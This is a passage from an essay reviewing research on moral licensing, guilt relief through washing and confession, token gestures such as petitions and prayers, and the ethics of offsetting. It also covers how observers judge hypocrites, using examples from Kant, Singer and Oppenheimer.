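Washing is an especially clear test of the second link because it does nothing to repair the harm a person has done. In *Washing Away Your Sins* (2006), the psychologists Zhong and Liljenquist asked 45 people to describe something unethical they had done. Some then cleaned their hands with an antiseptic wipe. The researchers next asked everyone to take part in another study without pay, to help a graduate student who badly needed volunteers. Among those who had not cleaned their hands, 74 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of those who had. The people who had cleaned their hands also reported less guilt and other moral emotion.

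With about 22 people in each group, the data were compatible with a drop in volunteering of anywhere from about 6 to 60 percentage points. If the result were reliable, it would strongly support the second link, because the researchers changed how people felt without giving them any way to make amends, then measured their willingness to help.

Later attempts to replicate the original results failed. In *Is Cleanliness Next to Godliness?*, Fayard and colleagues (2009) used larger samples and did not find that cleaning one's hands reduced volunteering. In *Out, Damned Spot*, Earp, Everett and colleagues (2014) repeated a different experiment from the original paper, in which people who had copied out a story about sabotaging a colleague rated cleaning products as more desirable. They found no such effect in Britain, the United States or India. That experiment tested whether guilt makes people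 want to wash, so its failure to replicate is little evidence about how washing affects later effort. Still, the volunteering result comes from one small study and was not replicated, so it adds almost no support to the claim that relieving guilt makes people less likely to make amends.

### Donations before and after confession

Critics worry most about confession, which the experiments on praise, delay and washing leave out. In *The Effects of Confession on Altruism*, Harris, Benson and Hall (1975) asked churchgoers to donate to charity either before or after confession, and those asked before gave more.

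This is the closest test of whether expressing guilt lowers later effort, for three reasons. People confessed things they had actually done. They were then asked to give their own money, which is a small sacrifice. And the charity had no connection with what they had confessed, so the drop in donations cannot be because they had already made amends to the person they had harmed.

The study is still weak evidence, because it is a single field study from 1975, when researchers did not register their analyses in advance and journals had little interest in null results. It needs a modern replication before anyone relies on it.

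The lack of random assignment to confession is a more serious problem. Everyone in the study had come to confess, so there was no group that felt guilty and kept quiet. Some people were asked on their way in and others on their way out. These groups differ in more than whether they have confessed. For example, people leaving may be in a hurry to get home. Even if the researchers had chosen at random whom to ask at which point, they would have randomized only the timing of the request.

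The study also lacks a neutral comparison group. People waiting to confess have been thinking about their sins, which may make them unusually generous. Those who give less after confessing may just be returning to their usual level of giving.

The setting makes it hard to generalise. A Catholic who confesses also receives absolution, the priest's declaration of God's forgiveness, and a penance, usually a set of prayers or a good deed. The drop in giving could come from the act of confessing, from being forgiven, or from the penance, since someone who has accepted a penance may reasonably think he has been told what he owes. A person who admits something to friends or in public gets no penance and can't count on forgiveness.

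Other research on confession suggests the opposite. In one experiment, Catholics recalled a sin they had committed and a time they were absolved of it. Those who recalled both before they could donate to the church gave significantly more than those who had recalled only the sin by then. The effect was stronger among people who believed more firmly in divine judgment. The participants were remembering a confession rather than making one, and they may have given out of gratitude to the church for forgiving them, which would not lead them to support an unrelated charity. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that relief from guilt simply removes the motive to give.

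In a doctoral dissertation on consumers who had failed to keep to a diet, a budget or an environmental goal, Mathras (2015) reported five experiments in which Catholics who confessed the failure were more motivated afterwards than Catholics who did not. The marketing researchers Haws and Lowe also ran five experiments, four about food and one about money, comparing people who confessed a lapse with people who kept it to themselves. According to the press-release service Newswise, confession sometimes strengthened people's self-control the next time and sometimes weakened it, and the researchers suspected that the difference depended on guilt. Breaking a diet leaves no victim to compensate, but these experiments include a comparison group that did not confess, which the church study lacked.

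In studies of moral cleansing, researchers who ask people to recall something bad they have done often have them write it down, as Rotella and Barclay did. This is a kind of confession, even if only a stranger reads it. If putting a misdeed into words were enough to remove the motive to repair, these tasks should produce little cleansing. Yet the average effect in Ferguson and colleagues' collection was 0.20 after recalled acts, not much below the 0.26 after acts that people had just performed. The comparison is indirect because nobody assigned people to remember a misdeed silently. Publication bias also probably inflates both figures.

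### Testing the whole chain

The outrage experiments address whether expression brings relief, and the experiments on praise, delay and washing address whether relief reduces effort. The confession study related expression to later effort without measuring guilt in between. None of these studies randomly assigned people to express guilt or keep it to themselves, measured whether their guilt fell, and then gave them a chance to make a costly repair.

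An experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *The Healing Practice of Confession* (2012) already used part of this design. Researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write a letter to God, write a letter about their regrets or do a neutral writing task. They measured guilt immediately before and after the writing and again two weeks later. To test the chain, they would also need to give participants a chance to put something right, ideally the thing they had written about, and include a group that thought about a misdeed without writing about it.

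Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that confessing lowers guilt by 0.4 standard deviations, about as much as outrage seemed to among the readers whom the article blamed, and that a fall of one standard deviation in guilt reduces repair by 0.3. The effect of confession on repair is the product of the two:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. Even if both links are real, an experiment with 45 people would almost certainly miss their combined effect.

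Confession could also affect repair for reasons unrelated to guilt. A man who tells his neighbour that he broke her fence gives her reason to expect him to mend it, and he will look worse if he doesn't. If that pressure increased repair by 0.12, it would cancel out the effect of relief. The pressure depends on who hears the confession. If he confesses to his sister instead, she is unlikely to check whether he mended the fence.

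## Token gestures and the costlier help they might replace

Campaigners worry that supporters who sign a petition or wear a ribbon will then give less money or time to the same cause. Critics call such gestures "slacktivism", a blend of "slacker" and "activism". Several researchers have tested the idea by having some people make a token gesture and then asking everyone for more substantial help.

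If gestures do reduce help, they could do so in at least five ways:

| Route | What has changed for the person | When help should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Self-image satisfied | She has shown herself that she cares | Even if nobody saw the gesture |
| Reputation secured | Other people have seen that she cares | Only if others saw the gesture |
| Guilt relieved | She no longer feels bad | Only if she felt guilty beforehand |
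| Problem thought solved | She believes less remains to be done | Even if somebody else made the gesture |
| Time or money used up | She has less left to give | Only if the gesture took a noticeable amount of either |

A satisfied self-image and a secured reputation both lead to licensing. But someone who thinks the problem is solved doesn't need moral permission to stop helping, because she sees no reason to do more.

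Most experiments on token gestures concern self-image, reputation or the belief that the problem is solved. They provide little evidence about time and money, because signing a petition or pinning on a badge takes seconds. The best evidence on guilt still comes from research on confession and outrage.

### Public and private gestures

Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, tested whether it matters who sees the gesture. Some participants received a pin in a small envelope, while others wore it visibly on a coat or shirt. The researchers then asked participants to donate to the cause. People helped more after a private gesture than after a public one. The researchers argue that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one draws people's attention to their own values, which they then act on.

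This gap is between people who made public gestures and people who made private ones, so it does not show that public gestures replace real help. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* reports that in two of the studies, people who had made a gesture did not differ significantly from people who had made none. The private pin may have increased giving while the public one had no effect. If so, a charity that hands out public pins would be wasting them but not losing donations.

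Lane and Dal Cin (2018) got the opposite result when they asked people to share a video about a social cause on Facebook, either publicly or anonymously. Sharing publicly made people more willing to volunteer than sharing anonymously. The researchers had expected the reverse, and the wish to make a good impression did not explain the difference.

The three blood-donation experiments in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* varied people's motives instead of their audience. Participants first imagined themselves in a story about either helping an old person or trying to impress a job interviewer. Half of them then made a gesture in support of blood donation.

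| Gesture | Later help | Effect after the helping story | Effect after the interview story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a badge (184 people) | Signing up to work on a campaign for a few hours | More signed up (odds ratio 4.07, p = .013) | Not significant |
| Writing a slogan online (145 people) | Intention to give blood | Not significant | Not significant |
| Writing a slogan on campus (154 people) | Going to give blood at a campus drive, by their own report | Not significant | Fewer went (odds ratio 0.10, p = .043) |

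The last result is one of the few in which a gesture seems to have replaced a real sacrifice. The odds of giving blood were a tenth as high among people who had written a slogan (odds ratio 0.10), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.93, so the true drop could be almost total or very slight. Across all three experiments combined, a gesture increased help by d = 0.31 after the helping story and reduced it by 0.26 after the interview story. Neither effect was statistically significant, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out one large enough to matter.

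The stories may also have failed to create the intended motives. In the online experiment, people who read about the job interview reported slightly less concern with impressing others than people who read about helping (3.17 vs. 3.43, p = .166). The experiments are therefore a weak test of the reputation route.

### Signing a petition, then donating

Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, used two real petitions on the White House website. After a gunman attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012, one petition called for a ban on assault rifles and another opposed one. The researchers showed 759 Americans the petition that matched their views and invited 529 of them, chosen at random, to sign it. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $5 bonus to give away. Half of the participants could give to an organisation on their side of the gun debate, and the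 rest to an education charity.

| Group | Gave to the gun organisation | Gave to the education charity |
|---|---|---|
| Not invited to sign | 46.5% | 58.6% |
| Invited and signed | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| Invited and declined | 41.7% | 54.8% |

People who signed the petition were more likely to support the gun organisation than people who had not been invited to sign, a consistency effect. Signers were no less likely to give to an education charity, although Lee and Hsieh had expected licensing when the charity was unrelated to the petition.

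The signers had chosen to sign, however, and probably cared more about guns to begin with. Lee and Hsieh adjusted for the strength of people's attitudes, past donations and several other differences, and signers still had 1.9 times the odds of giving to the gun organisation. These adjustments can't remove differences that the researchers didn't measure.

The invitation itself was random, so a fairer comparison is between everyone who received it, including those who declined, and everyone who did not. Across both charities, invited people gave $1.25 on average and the others gave $0.98 (p = .01). For the gun organisation alone, 55.3 percent of the invited group gave something, 8.8 percentage points more than the group without an invitation. If the invitation had no effect on the people who declined, the whole increase must have come from the 64 percent who signed:

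8.8 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 14 percentage points

Signing would then have raised the share of signers who gave from about 49 to 63 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly a 3-point drop to a 31-point rise. The experiment therefore shows no sign that signing replaced giving, but a small reduction in giving remains possible.

Declining may also have affected donations. Among those who gave to education, decliners gave $2.58 on average, compared with $1.99 in the group that received no invitation. Lee and Hsieh interpret this as moral cleansing by people who felt bad about refusing. But decliners were no more likely to give at all, and because they too had selected themselves, they may have already differed from the group that received no invitation.

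An experiment in Singapore found that signing an online petition reduced donations. *Signing online petitions dampens donations* (2024), a summary from Nanyang Technological University, describes how the communication researchers Kim Nuri and Kim Hye Kyung paid 190 students S$10 (about US$7.56) each. The students ranked three causes: elderly care, mental health and reducing plastic waste. Some were then invited to sign a petition for their favourite cause, and all the students decided how much of their S$10 to give to it. Those who signed were half as likely to donate as those who did not.

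The drop was larger among students who signed privately than among those who signed publicly. This is the reverse of what Kristofferson and colleagues found, and it fits better with the idea that signing satisfied the students' self-image than with the idea that it secured their reputation. It would take a larger replication to settle the question. If the researchers split the students evenly into three groups, each had about 63 people, enough to reliably detect an effect size of about 0.5 but not a smaller one.

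Schumann and Klein (2015) also reported that people asked to post a comment on a campaign website were less willing to join an offline action than people who had only looked at the site. They did not measure whether people attended.

Self-perception should work only when people make the gesture freely, but no petition experiment can randomly assign a free choice. If researchers require people to sign, they remove the feature that might lead to commitment, and if they let people refuse, the signers are self-selected. In four preregistered studies with 1,204 people, Bingley (2026) tested whether symbolic support for a disadvantaged group could motivate more concrete collective action, and found different results for voluntary and involuntary gestures. People who sign a charity's petition do so voluntarily, so experiments that require a signature may not predict what they will do afterwards.

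A low donation rate among a campaign's online supporters does not by itself show that joining replaced giving. Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments* reports that the Save Darfur cause on Facebook had 1.2 million members, but less than 1 percent of them donated, and it raised nearly $100,000 in almost three years. These figures do not show how many members would have donated without the page.

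In *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, Leach (2025) examined sharing petitions separately from signing them. Across nearly 1.3 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions, posts expressing outrage received more likes and reposts. But once the analysis accounted for how far the posts had spread, outrage was associated with fewer signatures. People may share outrage without acting on it, but the study compared petitions, so it cannot show whether sharing a post made any individual less likely to sign.

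### Thoughts and prayers

American politicians often respond to disasters by offering "thoughts and prayers", and critics often accuse them of doing so instead of helping. Thunström (2020), in *Thoughts and Prayers*, tested whether the gesture reduces donations. Participants read about the victims of a hurricane and received money that they could keep or give to the victims through the Red Cross. Before deciding, some prayed for the victims and others took a moment to think about them. Only Christians were asked to pray, so these results cover Christians alone:

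| Experiment | No gesture | After thinking | After praying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Harvey, any amount up to $5 | $1.98 | $2.38 | $1.23 |
| Hurricane Florence, any amount up to $5 | $2.06 | Not tested | $1.51 |
| Hurricane Florence, 50 cents or nothing | 46% gave | 48% gave | 52% gave |

In the first experiment, praying reduced gifts by 75 cents (p = .024), while thinking had no significant effect. Gifts were also smaller after praying in the second experiment, but the evidence was weaker (p = .061). In the third, praying made no significant difference (p = .388). Thunström preregistered only the first experiment.

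Her explanation is that many Christians regard prayer as help. In a separate survey, 68 percent of Christians agreed that their prayers might relieve some of the recipient's distress. Only 22 percent of all respondents, religious or not, agreed when the question was about their thoughts. Thunström built this difference into a model of a donor who has e dollars and gives d of them:

U = e − d + g(d) + α × v(βr + d)

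U is the donor's overall satisfaction, which he tries to maximize. It includes the money he keeps (e − d), the pleasure of giving (g) and the victims' wellbeing as he sees it (v), weighted by how much he cares about them (α). βr is the good he thinks his prayer has done, in dollars. Each extra dollar of help improves the victims' wellbeing by less than the one before.

Suppose a man who prays for someone in need wants to provide $2 worth of help and takes no pleasure in giving itself. If he thinks his prayer was worth 75 cents, he will give $1.25. Praying may also make him more sympathetic. If it raises the help he wants to provide to $2.40, he will give $1.65. Prayer reduces his gift only if he credits it with more help than the extra sympathy makes him want to provide. If he enjoys giving, a prayer worth 75 cents will replace less than 75 cents of his donation.

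The donor in this model gives less because he believes he has already provided part of the help in another form, not because he is using a licence. His reasoning is closer to thinking the problem partly solved. But Thunström also draws on the licensing literature, and her experiments cannot separate the two explanations. In *Do prayers to private charities crowd out giving?*, James (2026) registered a trial in March 2026 that could separate them. It was designed to tell some of its 800 Christian participants that one or a hundred other people had already prayed for the victims of a winter storm. Participants who have not prayed themselves have earned no licence, so if they still give less, it is probably because they believe the prayers helped.

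People prayed for an average of 16 seconds, so the time it took does not explain the result. Some may have given less because they disliked being asked to pray. Thunström tried to prevent this by inviting people to pray only if they felt comfortable doing so.

The 50-cent experiment is harder to interpret. Thunström suggests that small gifts may be too trivial to show an effect, or that praying may have worked as a foot in the door. Her model also allows for another explanation. A donor whose ideal gift fell from $2 to $1.25 would still give 50 cents, so his answer would not change. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly an 8-point drop in the share who gave to a 21-point rise.

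Later evidence on prayer is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues' audit included a task in which Christians prayed before deciding whether to donate, and the result was not significant in either direction. Shogren and Thunstrom (2019), in *Do people use thoughts and prayers as substitutes or complements to charity*, registered an experiment in which some donors could send prayers along with their money or instead of it. *Post-Registration Addendum for AEARCTR-0004724* (2025) reports that prayers displaced money in that experiment and describes a plan to repeat it with 1,300 people after Hurricane Debby.

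Giving people the option of prayer differs slightly from asking them to pray. Someone who would feel mean giving nothing can send a prayer and keep the money, so the option may work by providing a graceful way to refuse. The repeat experiment was designed to test whether virtue signalling or social norms explain the effect. *Is sharing caring?* describes a similar experiment in which people can send a charity a supportive message, with or without a donation. The experiment varies whether others can see the decision, which could help show whether concern for reputation plays a part.

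The amount at stake may explain some of the conflict between these studies. In Thunström's last experiment people could give only 50 cents, and in Lee and Hsieh's they had a one-in-ten chance of $5, worth 50 cents on average. Giving did not drop in either. It did drop in Singapore and in Thunström's other two experiments, where people were deciding what to do with at least $5. Lee and Hsieh suggested that licensing might occur only when the second act is costly enough for people to want an excuse not to do it. But the studies differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have varied the stakes within a single large experiment.

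### Small policies and large ones

Small measures might also weaken political support for more effective ones. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Some of them, chosen at random, reported what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear plant shut down. They were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among people who had done more.

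The experiment measured the effect of reminding people of their efforts to save energy, not the effect of the efforts themselves, because everyone in the study had been free to make them. The reminder resembles the recall tasks in licensing experiments, and people might have felt that they had done their share. But Werfel found signs that their beliefs had changed. After the reminder, they saw individual action as more important relative to government regulation, and energy and the environment as less important issues.

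In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) studied a green-energy default, which enrols households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. This is a nudge, a policy that steers choices without forbidding or taxing anything, and it requires almost nothing of anyone. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for a carbon tax.

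The researchers attributed this to false hope that the problem could be solved cheaply. Suppose a country needs to cut emissions by 10 percent, and the default would cut them by 1 percent. A voter who thinks the default would cut them by 9 percent will see little need for a tax. She is mistaken, but she isn't excusing herself from anything. A voter with a moral licence could know the correct figure and still feel that supporting the default had earned her the right to oppose the tax.

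Information can correct a false belief, but it may not remove a moral licence. When Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the nudge would achieve and presented the tax as less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and support for the nudge did not change. This favours the false-belief explanation, although a licence might also weaken once people learn that their good deed achieved little.

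Both studies measured opinions about a tax that nobody had to pay. Their results also do not show that every small measure undermines a larger one. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) concluded in *Moderating spillover* that focusing on people's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Werfel's result may depend partly on its setting, since Japanese households had recently made an unusual national effort to save electricity and had more reason than most to think their own actions were enough.

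## Whether doing less afterwards is wrong, and how others judge it

Researchers who study licensing treat a smaller donation and a theft as the same kind of result, because in both cases people behaved less morally than the comparison group. But someone who gives less today because she gave yesterday may have done nothing wrong, while stealing is wrong however generous the thief was the day before.

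### Duties that leave room

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant distinguished duties that require particular acts, such as repaying a loan on the promised day, from duties that require people to adopt an aim. The duty of beneficence is of the second kind. It requires people to make the happiness of others one of their own aims, but it does not specify whom they should help, when or how much. Kant called this leeway latitude. A woman who gave to a food bank yesterday can therefore walk past a collection tin today without failing in her duty.

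Philosophers disagree about how much latitude Kant meant to allow. He wrote that it lets us limit one duty by another, as when someone puts her parents' needs before a neighbour's, but does not let us make exceptions. On a strict reading, the woman needs a competing duty to justify keeping her money, and yesterday's gift is no excuse by itself. The philosopher Thomas Hill defended a more lenient reading, on which someone committed to helping others may sometimes decline just because she would rather do something else. On both readings, a person who gives once and then finds a reason to refuse every later request fails in his duty, because he has not made other people's happiness his aim.

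The freedom to choose when to help also seems to end in emergencies. Someone who pulled a child from a pond on Monday can't let another drown on Tuesday because she has done her share. Peter Singer, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), argued that people have much the same duty to relieve distant famine, so they should keep giving until they would have to sacrifice something of comparable importance. On his view, a past gift affects how much someone should give now only because it leaves her with less money.

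Many people who "behaved less morally" in licensing experiments did nothing wrong, unless Singer is right. Rotella and Barclay's participants, for example, were free to keep their 25 cents. A gesture can still replace costly action in such cases and leave the cause worse off, but a campaigner who loses a donation this way usually has no grounds for accusing the donor of wrongdoing.

Duties not to harm or endanger others allow no such leeway. Ten years of sober driving do not make it permissible to drive drunk once, because passengers and pedestrians are entitled to a sober driver on every journey. The remaining question is whether some other good deed could make up for driving drunk.

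### Whether a good deed can cancel a harm

The idea of moral credits describes how people feel about their good deeds. Philosophers who write about moral offsetting ask whether that feeling could ever be correct, so that pairing a harmful act with a good one makes the harmful act permissible.

Carbon dioxide is the most favourable case for offsetting. Suppose a passenger's flight adds a tonne of it to the atmosphere, and she pays to have another tonne removed at the same time. John Broome argued in *Climate Matters* (2012) that people who fully offset their emissions add nothing to the atmosphere on balance, and so do no harm by emitting. On this view, the offset prevents the harm rather than compensating victims for it.

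William MacAskill made a similar argument in *Doing Good Better* (2015), in reply to satirists who compared buying carbon offsets to having an affair and then paying another couple to stay faithful. He argued that the payment does nothing for the betrayed spouse, whereas a carbon offset prevents the harm from happening. He thought offsetting meat-eating by persuading someone else to become vegetarian was closer to the affair, because the animals that suffer are not the ones the persuasion spares.

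Tyler John, Amanda Askell and Hayden Wilkinson argued in *The Moral Inefficacy of Carbon Offsetting* (2024) that carbon offsets have the same problem. In practice, the emission and the offset happen at different times and places, so they do not undo each other. Together they cause climate harm to some people who would otherwise have been safe, and spare others. Most people who believe in a duty not to harm do not think that saving one stranger makes it permissible to kill another.

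One reply is that what matters is the risk to each person at the time of the decision. Suppose a factory's fumes give each of 1,000 villagers an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill, and the owner also cleans up a polluted well that was giving each of them the same chance. Nobody's overall risk has gone up, and the expected number of illnesses is still one. Before anyone falls ill, no villager has reason to object to the two acts together. But the fumes may later damage the lungs of a villager whom the well would never have harmed. Whether she has a complaint depends on whether people are owed protection from added risk or from the harm itself. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity examined this kind of case in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022) and concluded that pairing the acts only sometimes makes the conduct permissible.

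Another reply denies that it matters who the victims are. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would see no difference between harming nobody and harming one person while saving another. But even on this view the factory owner has little excuse, because cleaning the well without releasing the fumes would have had the best result.

A good deed can offset a harmful one only if it would not have happened without the harmful one. If the owner had cleaned the well years earlier, for unrelated reasons, the villagers would already have had the lower risk when the fumes arrived, and the fumes would make them worse off by the full amount. In most licensing experiments the good deed is already done when the temptation comes, so even if offsetting is sometimes legitimate, it would not justify those lapses. Offsetting fits moral cleansing better, because there the good deed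 is a response to the bad one.

Despite these arguments, a good deed may still cancel a risk in a few cases. It has the best chance when it protects the same people, lowers their risk by at least as much, takes effect before the harm arrives and would not have happened anyway. A tobacco executive who gives to an anti-smoking charity meets few of these conditions. Even if his gift helped as many people quit smoking as his marketing persuaded to start, the people who quit would not be the ones he persuaded, who could still complain.

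### What a good record does for a reputation

Observers are often more lenient than these arguments justify. Effron and Monin's participants were more willing to excuse a sexual harasser who had fought adolescent drug use, although that work had not helped his victim.

People can show this leniency without being mistaken about right and wrong. A judge may give a shorter sentence to a man of previously good character without doubting his guilt. Similarly, a good record can be a reason to think better of a person, or to expect him to behave better in future, even though his act is as wrong as it would have been for anyone else. The leniency becomes a mistake if people start to treat the act itself as acceptable, or the victim's complaint as weaker.

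The leniency disappeared when the harasser had campaigned against harassment, because he then looked like a hypocrite. We need to know what people object to in hypocrisy to know when good deeds or moral statements will count against someone.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

Someone who condemns a practice and then does it seems more hypocritical than someone who does it first and condemns it later, because the second person may have changed their ways. Both people are inconsistent, so inconsistency alone does not explain why one seems more hypocritical.

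Jordan, Sommers and colleagues proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. A woman who condemns illegal music downloads implies that she doesn't make them herself. If she does, she has misled her audience and enjoyed a better reputation than she earned. In their experiments, condemning a practice made a person seem moral, and was more convincing than directly claiming to behave well.

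The researchers then compared reactions to people who broke a rule and said different things about it. The results, as their abstract and Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describe them, were roughly as follows:

| What the downloader says | How others judge her |
|---|---|
| Nothing | As someone who downloads music illegally |
| "I don't download music illegally" | Better than if she had condemned it |
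| "Downloading music illegally is wrong" | Worst |
| "It's wrong, though I sometimes do it" | No worse than if she had said nothing |

The second row is the most surprising, because people thought less of the woman who condemned downloading than of the one who denied doing it, even though only the denial was certainly a lie. This fits the false-signal theory, since condemnation had been the more convincing signal.

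The last row describes what the researchers call an honest hypocrite. Her admission spares her the extra penalty for hypocrisy, but the comparison does not show that it makes people blame her less for downloading. People judge her the same as somebody who did the same thing and kept quiet. She also admits it while condemning the practice, before anyone has caught her, so the result may not apply to a politician who confesses once the newspapers have the story.

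### Feeling better than one deserves

The false-signal theory doesn't easily explain why people who deceive nobody can seem hypocritical. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, suggested that people object more generally to anyone who gets an unearned moral benefit, such as looking virtuous to others or having a clear conscience. If so, a person who does good in complete secrecy could still seem hypocritical.

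They tested this in seven experiments with 3,468 participants. In most of them, people read about an employee of a harmful company who secretly did good in his spare time. For some participants, the good deed directly opposed his work, as when he promoted tobacco and volunteered to fight tobacco addiction. For others, it was unrelated, as when he promoted tobacco and volunteered to fight obesity. The researchers swapped the jobs and causes so both groups read about the same good deeds.

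Participants judged the employee more hypocritical when his good deed opposed his work. In one experiment with 317 participants of many nationalities, his average hypocrisy rating was 3.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 when the deed was unrelated to his work. The experiment used 20 situations, including a factory farm and a school that charged high fees for poor teaching. Every participant whose answers the researchers checked understood that nobody else knew what the employee had done, so he could not have been trying to impress anyone.

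Across the experiments that made this comparison, the average effect on perceived hypocrisy was d = 0.44, and the effect on praise was much smaller, a reduction of 0.18. Participants did not think badly of the employee. In three of the experiments, his hypocrisy score was below the middle of the scale even when his good deed opposed his work, and in the two of those that measured praise, his praise score was above 5 out of 7. A secret donation to the people one's employer harms still looks good, though it may look slightly worse than a donation to somebody else.

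It can also look better than giving nothing. Another experiment asked participants to judge the founder of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Those who learned that he was faithful to his wife found him more hypocritical than those who learned nothing about his marriage (5.23 compared with 4.62). But they also judged him more favourably overall (3.10 compared with 2.52), because being faithful is a virtue even in someone who runs such a website.

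Observers therefore seem to apply nearly the opposite standard from the one the offsetting argument suggests. A tobacco executive who wants his donation to come as close as possible to cancelling the harm he does should help smokers, but to avoid looking like a hypocrite he should give to an obesity charity instead. Observers appear to be responding to what the donation reveals about his motives. When the good deed opposed the work, participants were much more likely to think that guilt motivated it (4.78 compared with 3.48), and the more they thought so, the more hypocritical they found him. That link is only a correlation, so the researchers ran another experiment that varied his guilt directly.

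In that experiment, 1,008 people from Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand read about the head of a company that sold dangerously addictive painkillers. He secretly gave money to an art museum. Some participants read nothing about his feelings. The others read that he had felt increasingly guilty about the company, and that the donation had relieved his guilt either completely or not at all.

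| What participants read | Guilt they thought he felt afterwards | Hypocrisy | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donation relieved his guilt | 2.18 | 5.33 | 2.53 |
| Nothing about his feelings | 2.38 | 4.76 | 3.21 |
| He still felt guilty | 5.09 | 4.48 | 3.37 |

Participants judged the man whose guilt went away to be the most hypocritical, praised him the least, and thought he felt better than he deserved to. O'Connor and colleagues concluded that trying to ease one's conscience with a good deed looks hypocritical only if the guilt goes away.

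The first two rows suggest that people may object more to relieving guilt with a donation than to a lack of guilt. Participants who read nothing about the man's feelings assumed that he felt almost as little guilt as the man whose donation had relieved it. If people mainly objected to a lack of guilt, they should have rated the two men about equally hypocritical, but the ratings differed by more than half a point.

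People might instead object to guilt relief because it helps a person carry on doing harm. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment by having the employee try to leave his company and fail, for instance because there were no other jobs. His good deeds could not be the reason he stayed, but when they opposed his work, they made him seem just as hypocritical as when he was free to leave (d = 0.47 versus 0.49). This suggests that observers judge whether he deserves to feel better, not whether feeling better will make him behave worse.

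Participants made all of these judgements about fictional or distant people, based on short written descriptions. They also knew for certain what the man felt and that he had told nobody, which observers rarely know about a real executive.

### When an admission pays

Both sets of experiments suggest that a person can improve how others see him without changing what he does. An honest hypocrite avoids the penalty for hypocrisy by admitting that he does what he condemns, and he can keep doing it. The head of the painkiller company seemed less hypocritical when he still felt guilty than when participants knew nothing about his feelings, although he sold the same pills in both cases. If observers judge people more favorably for feeling guilty, people who don't feel guilty have a reason to say they do.

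The man's persistent guilt gave him only a small advantage. It lowered his hypocrisy score by 0.28 points (d = 0.24) but did not significantly increase the praise he received (p = .075). Participants also learned about his guilt from a narrator they had no reason to doubt. If he had said in an interview that he could not sleep, they might have suspected him of wanting sympathy.

In 1948 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, wrote in *Technology Review* that "the physicists have known sin". Time's *Expiation* reported the article as a frank admission of guilt. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, reportedly remarked of Oppenheimer that people sometimes confess a sin to take credit for it.

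The remark is hearsay and exists in more than one wording. People usually trace it to the recollections of von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam, another mathematician who worked on the bombs. It is best treated as a good illustration of a suspicion, not as evidence about Oppenheimer's motives.

The suspicion makes sense because confessing to a great harm also means claiming to have had the power to cause it. Oppenheimer wrote that the physics that had played the decisive part in the bomb "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". A reader could take that as an admission or a boast. According to a letter in Physics Today's *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb*, Oppenheimer often said he did not want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but after Hiroshima he was also frequently proud of his role.

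Someone can be proud of solving a problem and horrified by what the solution did, so Oppenheimer's pride does not show that his guilt was false. In 1949 he chaired the committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and his opposition was one of the charges against him when the government withdrew his security clearance in 1954. This opposition, which harmed him, is better evidence of his concern than the article was, though it does not prove that guilt moved him. Von Neumann, who supported the hydrogen bomb, also had his own reasons to make light of Oppenheimer's scruples.

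### The case for admitting it anyway

If observers judged hypocrites who admit their hypocrisy as harshly as those who don't, some might reform. But a person who condemns smoking and sells cigarettes could escape the penalty more easily by no longer condemning smoking. If selling cigarettes earns him $200,000 a year and looking like a hypocrite is as bad for him as losing $10,000, he will keep the job whether or not admitting his hypocrisy would help his reputation. The admission replaces reform only if the penalty would otherwise have made him quit. In many cases he would otherwise have stayed silent, and other people would have learned less.

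An insider's disclosure can be valuable to others whatever his motive. If an executive says that his company's painkillers are more addictive than doctors believe, a patient can act on the warning even if the executive gave it to be admired for his candour. His position makes the warning more credible, since most people in his job would have reason to deny it. If he says only that his industry troubles him, the patient learns almost nothing, although the statement may improve the executive's image just as much.

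Honesty also matters apart from its results. The executive owes it to his colleagues and customers not to mislead them about what he believes, even if he is too weak or too well paid to do anything else. Being honest doesn't fulfill his duty to stop endangering patients, for the same reason that a good record doesn't. Observers can credit him for telling the truth without blaming him any less for the pills.

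In one respect they can blame him more. Before he spoke, he might have claimed not to know how dangerous the pills were. Once he has said publicly that they kill people, he can no longer claim ignorance about any he sells afterwards, and a journalist or a court can quote him. A specific admission is therefore riskier than a vague one, and riskiest if he has said what he would do about the danger and by when, because anyone can then check whether he did it.

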